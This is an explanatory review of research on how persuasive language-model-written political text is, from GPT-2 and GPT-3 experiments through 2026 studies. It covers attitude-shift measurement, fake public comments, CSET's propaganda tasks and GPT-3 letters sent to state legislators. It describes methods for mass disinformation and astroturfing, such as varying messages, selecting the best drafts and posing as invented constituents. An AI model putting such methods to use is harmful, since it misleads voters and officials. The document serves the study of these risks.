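# How well language models write persuasive political text, from GPT-3 to the models of 2026

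## How language models write arguments and how persuasion is measured

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, language models have been able to write letters, articles and speeches for either side of political disputes such as gun control and abortion rights. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments to test whether this text changes people's minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews the studies that appeared up to October 2025 and defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behavior in a specified direction.

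### From a prompt to a letter

The user supplies a prompt, the instruction or example text that the model answers or continues. For *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-3.5 in December 2022 for a message of about 250 words that could persuade a reader to agree with the sentence "We should enforce an assault weapon ban." The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process a few hundred times, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous number of passages and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

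One prompt can produce many different letters because the model's next token is drawn at random, according to the probabilities. Suppose (the figures are invented) that after the words "A ban would" the model gives "save" a probability of 40 percent and "reduce" 30 percent, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. If the program draws "save", "lives" becomes likely and the letter may go on to mass shootings. If it draws "reduce", the next lines may be about crime rates. Small early differences like this add up over the text. Users can turn the randomness down, and with none left the program takes the most probable token every time and produces nearly the same letter. Bai and colleagues kept some randomness and collected 50 different messages from their one prompt, averaging 285 words. They then gave each reader one of the 50 at random, so that their result did not depend on a single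 draft. No step in this process checks whether a claim is true, and a made-up statistic can read as fluently as a real one.

Users can steer a model's output through the prompt, and developers can steer it through further training. Few-shot prompting means putting a few finished examples in the prompt for the model to imitate; GPT-3 could already imitate sample letters to legislators. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the effect ends with that prompt. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen collection of texts. Post-training is the wider term for all training after the first stage, including fine-tuning. It teaches a model to follow instructions or to pursue a goal such as persuasion. A plain request like the one about assault weapons depends on post-training, since a model fresh from its first stage may well continue a request with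 more requests.

In preference optimization, another common form of post-training, the developer collects pairs of texts, marks the better one in each pair, and adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the better one more probable. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) tests versions of one model from different stages of training. One group of participants reads texts from the model after fine-tuning on conspiracy material, another reads texts from it after a second round of fine-tuning on persuasive writing, and a third reads texts from the version that has also gone through preference optimization. Any difference between consecutive versions therefore comes from the added training stage. Of two more groups, one reads a neutral text and the other reads text written by GPT-4.

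A model can argue either side because its training text contains both sides. People have written many letters both for and against gun control, and a system that predicts text well has to predict both kinds. The prompt determines which kind is probable, so the user can change the side by replacing "for" with "against". Post-training can still make a model more likely to write for one side, or make it refuse, so each model needs to be tested for equal skill on both sides. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on how far a prompt can shift a model's apparent politics. Its prompts cast the model as a neutral, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The neutral versions generally declined to endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, and the partisan roles made endorsements diverge. The experiment measured approval of other people's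 messages, so it bears only indirectly on writing.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers have called model-written text successful when readers took it for human writing, when they found it credible, when an official replied to it, or when readers' views changed. A text can easily achieve one of these outcomes without the others.

Bai and colleagues asked their readers who had most likely written the message. Of those who had read a model's text, 94.4 percent chose something other than an artificial intelligence program, compared with 94.7 percent of those who had read human text, so the readers could not tell the two apart. But they were asked in December 2022, when ChatGPT was days or weeks old and few people had reason to suspect a machine. Their answers are weak evidence about readers in 2026, and they don't show whether the readers agreed with the message.

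In the same experiments, readers rated the model about 3.6 points better informed, 3.5 points more logical and 7 points less angry than the human writers, on scales from 0 to 100. Yet the model's messages and the human ones changed support for the policies by statistically indistinguishable amounts. Noels and colleagues treat perceived persuasiveness and trust in the source as proxies for persuasion, since a reader can judge a message well argued without changing their opinion. They cite an experiment by Böhm and colleagues in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author less competent but were just as willing to follow it.

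A reply from an official shows that the office treated the letter as worth answering, but it doesn't show that the letter persuaded the official. Legislators' offices routinely answer constituents, often through staff, and a courteous answer can come from someone who will vote the other way. Replies are still relevant to astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, because letters from invented constituents could mislead a politician about what voters want without persuading anyone.

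Only the last outcome, a change in the reader's view, is persuasion in the ordinary sense. Measuring it takes a comparison.

### Calculating an attitude shift

In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, then read a letter in favor of the tax, and the other half read about the history of skiing. Everyone then rates the tax again. For simplicity, both groups start with 100 people at each of the scores 10, 20, 30, 40, 48, 52, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Everyone who reads the letter goes up by 4 points, and everyone who reads about skiing goes up by 1, perhaps because the questionnaire made them think about the climate.

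| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Above 50 before | Above 50 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 50 | 54 | 50% | 60% |
| Control | 50 | 51 | 50% | 50% |

The letter group rose by 4 points and the control group by 1. The attitude shift is the difference, (54 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 3 points. Without the control group, the experimenter would have attributed all 4 points to the letter, including the 1 point that would have happened anyway. The control text can be almost anything unrelated to the issue. The skiing history comes from Bai and colleagues, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an unrelated video as the baseline for both a filmed human advocate and a chatbot. Many later studies use conversations with models and calculate the shift in the same way.

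Persuasion can also be measured by the share of people who agree, meaning those above 50. The 100 people who began at 48 ended at 52 in the letter group and at 49 in the control group. Agreement is therefore 60 percent with the letter and 50 percent without it, a difference of 10 percentage points. If those people had begun at 44, none would have crossed 50 and the difference would have been 0 percentage points, even though the letter would still have moved the average by 3 points. A change in the share who agree depends heavily on how many people start near 50.

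To compare studies that used different scales, researchers also divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. The standard deviation here is about 24.5 points, and 3 / 24.5 gives 0.12. The result still depends on whether the answers are recorded on a scale or as yes or no. For a yes-or-no answer, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes, which is 50 percentage points when p is one half. The 10 percentage points from the example then become 0.20 standard deviations. The same set of answers can therefore be correctly reported as 3, 10, 0.12 or 0.20, so two studies can be compared only when their units match.

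People's answers vary, so randomly assigned groups rarely start with exactly the same average support. Bai and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate the difference in final support between groups while holding each person's starting support constant. In their three experiments, the estimated shifts were about 2 to 4 points.

These figures also depend on which people and issues a study includes. Someone who starts at 100 on the scale cannot go higher, and in two of their three experiments Bai and colleagues left out anyone who started above 95. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) used ten issues on which average opinion was moderate and earlier work had shown that messages could measurably persuade people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* used topics with the most opinion change in a previous study, including whether the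 penny should stay in circulation. Choosing such issues makes sense for comparing models, because a strong message and a weak one get the same result on an issue where nobody changes their mind. But the resulting figures describe issues on which people can be persuaded, and should not be applied to an issue like abortion.

### How far human messages move people

A shift of 3 points is larger than the average effect of professional campaign advertisements. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people, with a car insurance advertisement as the control. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage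 points, too small to distinguish from zero even with that many people. Party, state and type of advertisement made little difference. Some weekly tests of 1,000 or 2,000 people produced much larger effects, up to 0.43 scale points according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck attribute this variation mostly to chance, which is a good reason to distrust a striking result from a single small experiment.

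In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. They included every test on file, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that had failed. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 races below the presidential level, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Some advertisements persuaded more than others, but familiar theories about tone, emotion or messenger predicted poorly which ones would.

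These effects were measured in surveys, among people who had just been shown the advertisement. Effects outside surveys are smaller still. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on general-election votes is zero. They found two rare exceptions, in which campaigns did persuade voters. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the other, the campaign contacted voters long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but it later faded.

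Most model-written messages in experiments argue for policies, and opinions on a policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a presidential candidate. Bai and colleagues provide a closer human comparison. They recruited ordinary people to write messages and offered a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. These messages moved support for a public smoking ban by 3.4 points and for an assault weapons ban by 2.4 points.

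### Why new information moves people more

Coppock (2016) found across 20 experiments that people change their political views in small steps, in the direction of the information they receive, whatever they believed at the start. No subgroup moved the opposite way. The pattern fits a weighted average of what a person already thinks and what the new message conveys:

new view = (w × old view + position of the message) / (w + 1)

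Here w is how many messages' worth of information the person already has. If a reader at 40 has met only three messages' worth of information on the subject, a letter whose content alone would justify 80 moves the reader 10 points, to (3 × 40 + 80) / 4 = 50. If the reader has met 99 messages' worth, the new view is 40.4. The formula doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so an unfamiliar falsehood, if the reader believes it, has the same advantage over a familiar argument as an unfamiliar fact.

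Voters may be hard to persuade because they are loyal to a party, or because they already know a lot about the candidates. Broockman and Kalla tested both explanations during the 2020 presidential election, in four survey experiments with 291 messages and 113,742 participants. Voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, which supports the second explanation. Broockman told The Ringer that the team had tested hundreds of messages about Donald Trump and that none had worked, unlike those about Joe Biden, who was less familiar to voters at the time. Advertising data from Hewitt and colleagues also fit this explanation. The average effect was largest in the 2018 races for lower offices and smallest in the 2020 presidential race, although the years and campaigns also differed in other ways.

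Abortion is one of the hardest topics on which to change people's minds. Most American adults have heard for years that the choice belongs to the woman, or that personhood begins at conception, and a competent letter on either side mostly repeats these arguments. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), which included abortion among its topics, cites research going back to 1971 that found people with entrenched views seldom change them. There is far more room to persuade readers about a tax credit they have never considered.

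When Bai and colleagues pooled their experiments on smoking and assault weapons, the language model's messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. The weighted average alone does not explain this, because it implies that, among people with equally firm opinions, those furthest from a message's position should move most.

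## 2019 to 2021: what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could write

### Mass comments before language models

Campaigns could flood a public consultation with text before language models wrote any of it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and internet companies, invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from favoring or blocking particular websites. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017) analyzed all 21.7 million comments submitted online from April 27 to August 30. Only 6 percent, about 1.3 million, were unique. The other 94 percent used prewritten text that people had found online or that advocacy groups had supplied, according to MediaPost's *Net Neutrality Commenters Used Fake Names, Temporary Emails, Canned Language*.

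Seven texts made up 38 percent of all submissions, and 30 texts made up more than 10 million, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting & Cable's report on Pew's findings. On July 19, 475,482 comments arrived in the same second. Pew found four bursts of more than 50,000 simultaneous comments, two for the rules and two against. At least ten of the repeated comments were submitted under the name "Elvis Presley", though a repeated comment isn't necessarily fake, since real people send form letters.

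Some campaigns varied their wording by swapping synonyms. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), Weiss illustrates the technique with a sentence from a campaign of 1.3 million comments. Each of the sentence's eight parts has three interchangeable phrases, such as "I strongly", "I want to" and "I'd like to", which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. But every version makes the same point in the same order, so analysts who found the pattern could group them all together. Weiss cites estimates that about 800,000 of the 22 million comments submitted were probably both unique and authentic. More than 99 percent of those 800,000 opposed the repeal of net neutrality, while about 17 million of the 22 million favored repeal.

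### News stories and public comments from GPT-2

A language model writes each text anew, so its comments need not share a template. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first released only a much smaller version of it. The company said it did this out of concern that people would use large models to generate deceptive or abusive language at scale (quoted in Lohn and Musser, 2021, *Disinformation at Scale*).

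Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested GPT-2's ability to write news. OpenAI, where Brundage worked, gave them early access to the model. They took a New York Times story about North Korea's protest over the seizure of one of its cargo ships, gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two, and let it write the rest. In the first experiment, about 1,500 people, recruited online in three rounds, each read one version and rated its credibility. Each round used a different size of GPT-2, from about 350 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

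Kreps and colleagues showed readers only the most credible of GPT-2's stories. They discarded those with grammatical mistakes, wrong facts or a wandering subject, since they expected a propagandist with some time and good English to do the same. One story they describe as gibberish drifted from North Korea into a long passage about Easter cake. Many errors still remained. The stories from the smallest model, reprinted in the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, mention a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee" that does not exist and explain DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Readers found the first batch credible enough that the researchers made the later rounds harder for the model by sometimes giving it one opening sentence instead of two. The genuine opening may have helped, because anyone who skimmed the story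 read real Times prose first.

In three experiments, Kreps and colleagues found that people largely could not tell GPT-2's text from human text, and that partisanship affected how credible a story seemed. Reading the stories did little to change anyone's views on foreign policy, as might be expected, since they were reports about a cargo ship rather than arguments for a policy.

In October 2019, the federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, was taking comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements. As a test, Weiss submitted 1,001 comments written by the smallest version of GPT-2, which he had fine-tuned for the subject. They made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments the agency received. When the comment period ended, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew them all.

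GPT-2's comments raised objections that a real opponent might, such as lost coverage, paperwork and cost to the state. Many included invented personal details. "I have been a social worker for over 35 years in ID," one begins. Others make no sense on a second reading. In one, the writer's daughter "was laid off from her job one week after her termination". Weiss then asked people to sort a sample of machine and human comments, and kept only the 108 who had first shown that they could recognize GPT-2's most obvious failures. On average they were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They labeled 69 percent of the machine comments and 67 percent of the human comments as human. Some human comments looked machine-written because they contained typing errors and stray brackets.

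Weiss also relied on human selection. He read 2,082 comments and threw out about half before anyone else saw them. That December, he acknowledged on a public mailing list that he could not simply have had GPT-2 produce 1,000 comments that all passed as human. At the same rejection rate, someone would have to read about 45 million drafts to match the 21.7 million comments of 2017. Weiss thought software could do much of the sorting, but he did not test this.

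### GPT-3 and the news-article test

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI did not make the model public, and outside researchers needed the company's permission to use it.

Brown and colleagues tested whether readers could recognize GPT-3's news articles when a program, rather than a person, chose and formatted the outputs. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 newser.com articles that were not in the training data and had the model write an article of about 200 words for each. GPT-3 tended to treat a proposed first sentence as a tweet and continue with replies, so the researchers put three complete news articles in the prompt as examples. About 80 Americans then read a mix of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-step scale from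 "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

The researchers repeated the test with seven smaller versions of the model, and with a deliberately bad one to check that people were paying attention. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Source of the generated articles | Parameters | Readers' accuracy |
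|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 160 million | 86% |
| Smallest GPT-3 version | 125 million | 76% |
| Middle-sized version | 2.7 billion | 62% |
| Second-largest version | 13 billion | 55% |
| Full GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the full model runs from 49 to 54 percent, so readers may have been guessing. Longer texts give readers more chances to notice something wrong, so Brown and colleagues ran a second test with articles of about 500 words, based on world news from Reuters. Accuracy for the full model was again 52 percent, compared with 88 percent for the bad model.

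Detection rates varied a good deal between articles. Only 12 percent of judgments were correct for an article about a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage, which was full of plausible dates, votes and references to The Washington Post. The easiest to detect, at 61 percent, was a celebrity story in which a television host says "You can change your mind" three times in a row. Brown and colleagues list repetition, non sequiturs, odd phrasing and factual errors as signs of machine text. GPT-3 had only a headline and no access to the events, so it had to make up the details. A reader who didn't already know the story could hardly tell which ones were false.

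*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports an independent test in which readers, again untrained, also failed to distinguish GPT-3's writing from human writing in three kinds of text. The researchers tried three ways of training readers. Showing them examples made them pay more attention to content and less to surface features such as style, but did not significantly improve their accuracy across all three kinds of text.

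### Six propaganda tasks

By 2021 it was fairly clear that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer over a few hundred words, and researchers had already sent state legislators letters it had written. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), including Lohn and Musser, spent about six months studying whether it could also do a propagandist's work, and published *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in May 2021. They tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, which spread false or misleading material on purpose. They treated it as part of a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompt, the model produces text, and the person edits or selects the results.

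GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on a single theme, such as climate change denial. CSET judged that it excelled at this with little human involvement. In 2017, people had produced many versions of a message by swapping synonyms into fixed slots, but GPT-3 could vary the whole message.

The second task was to expand a headline into a medium-length story with a given worldview. GPT-3 did this well but unevenly, and a small amount of fine-tuning made the results consistent. In Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021), Lohn says that after half an hour of training on a small dataset, "GPT was now a New York Times writer".

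The third task was to rewrite a news article from another point of view. Lohn and Musser give the example of an Associated Press report on the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, headlined "Trump doesn't ask backers to disperse after storming Capitol". GPT-3's version is headlined "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed". The original describes protesters overwhelming the police and delaying the count of electoral votes. In the rewritten passage, Trump watches the events with sadness and wants his supporters to be peaceful, though he "understands that passions run deep". The rewrite keeps the chaos at the Capitol but focuses on how Trump supposedly felt instead of what he failed to do. CSET rated the model's performance as reasonably good but cautioned that it had tried only a few articles.

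The fourth task was to invent material for conspiracy theories, and the researchers used QAnon, a movement built around cryptic posts from an anonymous "Q" who claimed to be a government insider. GPT-3 easily imitated the posts, which consist mostly of clipped questions and hints. Vice reported that the researchers decided on ethical grounds not to test the imitations on the public, so it is unknown whether followers would have believed them. The result shows only that GPT-3 could copy Q's style, which is fairly easy to copy because it is so fragmentary.

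The fifth task was to write messages for members of particular groups, often defined by race or religion, that would provoke some action or deepen a division. This is a hostile form of tailoring, which means adapting a message to what the writer knows about the reader. A human-machine team produced credible messages within minutes. GPT-3 also used stereotypes and racist language, which CSET singled out as a concern. The researchers judged the messages themselves, so "credible" means that the texts looked convincing to experts, not that they had divided anyone.

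### The survey on China and Afghanistan

Only the sixth task, persuasion, measured readers' opinions. The researchers chose two foreign policy questions, whether the United States should withdraw its troops from Afghanistan and whether it should sanction China. GPT-3 wrote short messages for and against each, some tailored to readers' political leanings, and the researchers selected which to use. Participants read the messages and gave their own positions. IFLScience reported that the 1,171 Americans in the sample found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63 percent of the time.

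The messages are a sentence or two long. One against sanctions calls them "senseless self-harm" that would make China less willing to cooperate on climate change, an argument likely to appeal to the left. One in favor says that President Obama failed to stand up to China and that President Trump must not make the same mistake. Trump had left office by the time CSET published its report, but GPT-3's training ended before the 2020 election.

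Participants' views moved towards the messages on both issues. The most widely reported result was that the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled among people who had read five messages against them. A doubling cannot be compared with a shift in percentage points unless the starting share is known, because an increase from 20 to 40 percent moves twice as many people as one from 10 to 20 percent. The topic also made a large effect more likely, since few Americans had probably thought much about sanctions on China.

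Human selection also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose that GPT-3's messages shifted opinion by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between messages. If an editor always recognized the best of ten, the chosen messages would shift opinion by about 3.5 points on average, compared with 2 points if the editor chose at random. Real editors fall between these extremes. They can remove messages that make no sense, but Hewitt and colleagues' study of campaign advertisements suggests that it is hard to predict which of several competent messages will persuade. CSET's survey therefore measured the combined effect of the model and a human editor, and it can't be used to determine how persuasive GPT-3's average message was or how much the selection added.

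The Next Web (2021) objected to the press coverage on these grounds, arguing that GPT-3 was "absolutely not capable" of duping humans on its own. This goes too far if duping means passing for a human, because Brown and colleagues had shown that GPT-3 could do that with no one choosing the articles. It is a fair objection to the claim about changing minds, since CSET had not tested unselected messages. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes CSET's conclusion that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization that employed hundreds of people and tried to influence the 2016 US election. CSET expected a model to help such a staff write more. Propagandists can select messages too, so the survey is realistic for a small campaign, but less so for a very large one, where nobody could read all the drafts.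 Later experiments measured GPT-3's effect more carefully, including one in which Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found its propaganda nearly as persuasive as real propaganda from Iran or Russia.

### Weaknesses and whether they mattered

CSET found that GPT-3 tended to lose focus as a story went on, drift towards extreme views and make plainly false statements. Its training data also limited what it could write about. CSET argued that these faults matter less in disinformation than in most writing, because the writer doesn't need the text to be true and may want it to be extreme. In a passage that Vice quotes, the researchers pointed out that QAnon is already "rife with outright lies". They added that a model can produce so many stories that one may spread even if most fail.

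False or extreme claims may not make conspiracy theories or messages meant to stir up anger less persuasive. They are more likely to matter in a comment to a government agency or a letter to a politician, where a false claim about a bill could lead the office to discard the message. An extreme message might also put off readers who disagree with it. CSET's survey could not show whether these faults reduce persuasion, because the researchers had chosen which messages people saw. An experimenter would have to show readers the bad messages along with the good ones.

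CSET considered its results a low estimate of what such systems could do, since a government with more money and fewer scruples could use them more fully. Cost was still a limit in 2021. Lohn and Musser estimated that GPT-3 would need about $65 million a year to write 8.5 million short messages a day, which is affordable for a state but not for most campaigns. They thought it very unlikely that machine-written messages could be identified from their wording, and CSET recommended looking for the fake accounts that spread them instead. Some of the evidence from 2017 would have remained even if a language model had written the comments, since the 475,482 that arrived in one second would have been just as conspicuous if each had been worded differently.

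## 2020: GPT-3 letters to state legislators on guns, policing and abortion

In 2020, Cornell University political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,100 US state legislators letters from constituents who did not exist. Students wrote about half of the letters, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The legislators did not know about the experiment, so their offices handled the letters as ordinary mail. Kreps and Kriner wanted to find out whether someone could use a language model to mislead legislators about which issues voters cared about. Their paper, *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, appeared in the journal New Media & Society in March 2023.

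### Writing and sending the letters

The letters covered gun control, reproductive rights, policing, education, health care and taxes. According to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), undergraduates from the student-run Cornell Political Union drafted emails arguing a right-wing or left-wing position on each issue. Kreps and Kriner gave GPT-3 twelve of these emails as examples, one for each side of each issue. GPT-3 then generated 100 letters for each of the twelve positions, or 1,200 in total.

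Kreps and Kriner write in their summary of the experiment, Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, that they "trained" GPT-3 on the student letters. This could mean fine-tuning, but few-shot prompting is much more likely. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3 to developers in December 2021, according to its *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), and a thread on its developer forum, *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, suggests that a trial version was available around the middle of that year. Twelve letters would also be very few for fine-tuning. The main reason for doubt is that Kreps was an early academic collaborator of OpenAI and might have had access to tools that other researchers lacked.

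If Kreps and Kriner did use prompting, all 100 left-wing letters on taxes, for example, may have imitated the same student letter. GPT-3 could process only about 1,500 words at a time, including its own output, so twelve letters would have fit into one prompt only if they were very short.

Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) describes the mailing. The researchers first called about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how many emails they received each week. They made up senders by combining common first names from the Social Security Administration with common surnames from the Census Bureau. A program then emailed each legislator every other day, sending four or five emails to each and 32,398 in total. On average, each legislator received as many letters written by students as by GPT-3, and the political side of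 each letter was random.

### Two letters against gun control

In a Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner print the first paragraphs of two right-wing letters on guns. In one, the writer complains about a television interview in which a founder of the group Students for Safer Schools said that current gun laws naturally lead to school shootings. The writer asks the legislator to oppose any bill to "ban or curtail the rights of gun owners". The other letter begins "I hope this letter finds you well" and thanks the legislator for serving "in this time of national turmoil". It says the pandemic and social unrest have made many citizens fear they may need their Second Amendment rights in daily life.

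Published accounts disagree about which letter GPT-3 wrote. Kreps and Kriner attribute the letter about the interview to a student and the one about the pandemic to GPT-3. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, by a former congressman who is their colleague at Cornell, reverses the attributions. The content of the letters supports the congressman's version, although the researchers should know best. Brown and colleagues took most of GPT-3's training text from web pages collected between 2016 and 2019, so the model could not have learned about the pandemic from those pages. It could have picked up the subject from its prompt, but the opening that Kreps and Kriner present as the student's doesn't mention the pandemic. One of the accounts must have swapped the labels, which suggests that the letters were hard to tell apart.

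### Reply rates

Blackwood reports that legislators replied to 17.3 percent of the students' letters and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. A campaign using GPT-3 could make up the difference by sending about 12 percent more letters, and extra letters cost very little when a model writes them.

The gap is small but probably not due to chance. By a simple calculation that treats every email as independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.8 percentage points between groups of this size. Gothamist's headline that politicians can't tell the difference is slightly too strong, because something about GPT-3's letters made offices a little less likely, on average, to answer.

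Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters and the students' letters at virtually identical rates on gun control and health care. On education, GPT-3's letters got more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, GPT-3's letters had reply rates up to about 4 percentage points lower.

The "4%" that Kreps and Kriner report fits their overall result only if it means percentage points. Gaps of about 4 points on three issues and about zero on the other three average 2 points, close to the 1.9 they found. If the 4% were a relative difference, the gap would be only about 0.7 points on each of the three issues.

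The researchers sent about 5,400 letters on each issue, or 2,700 of each kind if they divided them evenly. With groups of that size, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 2 points. GPT-3 may therefore have done a point better or worse than the students on guns and health care without the experiment detecting it. But chance alone probably doesn't explain why the gap was 4 points on some issues and zero on others, because it would seldom make the gaps on two issues differ by more than about 2.8 points.

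### Why the issues might differ

GPT-3's training data predated the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd in May 2020. This might explain the result for policing, because a letter that left out the protests could have seemed out of date. But the data also predated the pandemic, which dominated health policy that year, and GPT-3's letters on health care did as well as the students'.

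Letters about taxes might require local knowledge. Each state sets its own taxes, and a letter that doesn't mention them may look like something an advocacy group sent to everyone. But states also run much of education policy, where GPT-3 did no worse than the students, which weakens this explanation.

Legislators' own opinions could also have affected whether they replied. *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate*, a field experiment on British members of Parliament (MPs), cites earlier research suggesting that legislators respond differently to constituents who agree with them. Disagreement should have affected both kinds of letter in the Cornell experiment, because the researchers chose the political side at random. It could still have hurt GPT-3 more if its letters were more extreme, and CSET found in 2021 that its writing drifted towards extreme views. An extreme letter about abortion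 or the police may be easier to ignore than one about schools, though nobody has tested this.

The differences may also have come from the particular letters rather than the issues. If GPT-3 imitated one student letter per side and issue, a weak example could have weakened all 100 letters modeled on it. The students' letters were also the standard of comparison, so an unusually good student letter about taxes would have made GPT-3 look bad at taxes. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to have many students write about each issue and give GPT-3 several different examples. Until someone does this, the results are poor evidence that language models write better about guns than about abortion.

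### Rebecca Johnson and other errors

One of GPT-3's gun letters begins, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Gothamist quotes the reply from a conservative legislator, who agreed about the Second Amendment but was confused and asked, "Is your name Rebecca?" The legislator added that some names, such as Corey and Leslie, can belong to men or women, and requested a face-to-face meeting.

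This mistake may have been partly Kreps and Kriner's own, though they treat it as the model's. They had taken the senders' names from lists. If their program inserted "Rebecca Johnson" into a letter GPT-3 had written from a father's point of view, the name did not come from GPT-3.

The researchers also found that GPT-3 sometimes failed to keep to one ideology, especially in right-wing letters about guns. Their example is a letter that opens with "I am a rifle owner and hunter" and later calls owning a firearm a constitutional right. As described, this isn't a contradiction, since many hunters believe that.

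Both examples come from letters about guns, yet gun control was one of the issues on which GPT-3's letters got as many replies as the students'. The errors must have been rare, or most offices must have overlooked them.

Kreps and Kriner argue that a person would have to check the letters for such errors, which defeats the purpose of automating them. This is true for a campaign that writes a new letter for every email. But their experiment used 1,200 GPT-3 letters for about 16,000 emails, and one person could read that many letters in a few days. Weiss had read even more GPT-2 comments for his Medicaid test.

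### The clues legislators noticed

After the experiment, the researchers told the legislators about it, and several wrote back to explain what had made them suspicious. According to The New Republic, some ignored any email whose writer did not claim to live in the district. Others knew their districts so well that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. A legislator from a less affluent district said that constituents there "write like they talk", and had dismissed the more formal letters as spam or as mail from elsewhere.

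Most of these clues could also have exposed the students' letters, since the students did not live in the districts either and would have had the same trouble with a missing town or an unfamiliar name. This may help explain why more than 80 percent of the letters in both groups went unanswered, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3's letters got fewer replies. Formal language might explain the difference if GPT-3's letters were stiffer than the students'. The legislators also named these clues only after they had learned about the experiment, so they may have remembered being more suspicious than they were.

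Local knowledge is most useful in a small district. The researchers told Blackwood that members of Congress, who represent far more people, would find it harder to use.

Kreps and Kriner suggest that offices could also use detection software, which they say can recognize machine-written text with close to 90 percent accuracy. But suppose that a model wrote 5 of every 100 letters an office receives, and that the software judges 90 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag 4.5 of the 5 machine-written letters, but also 9.5 of the 95 human ones. If the office ignored every flagged letter, about two thirds of the letters it ignored would be from real constituents.

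### Whether a reply shows that a letter worked

Kreps and Kriner used replies as a measure of credibility, assuming that a busy legislator would ignore a robotic or nonsensical message and give priority to real constituents. The method comes from research on discrimination, in which experimenters email legislators under Hispanic, Black or Muslim aliases and compare the reply rates. Those experimenters can keep the letter the same and change only the name, so any gap must come from the name. A student's letter and a GPT-3 letter can differ in length, tone, argument and detail, so the gap of 1.9 points can't be traced to any one feature of GPT-3's writing.

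A reply also doesn't show that the office thought a human had written the letter. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, few legislators would have considered that a language model might have written it. If a letter looked odd, they were more likely to suspect a form letter or a prank. Rebecca Johnson's legislator noticed that something was wrong with her letter, GPT-3's best-known failure, but still wrote back, and that response counted toward GPT-3's reply rate.

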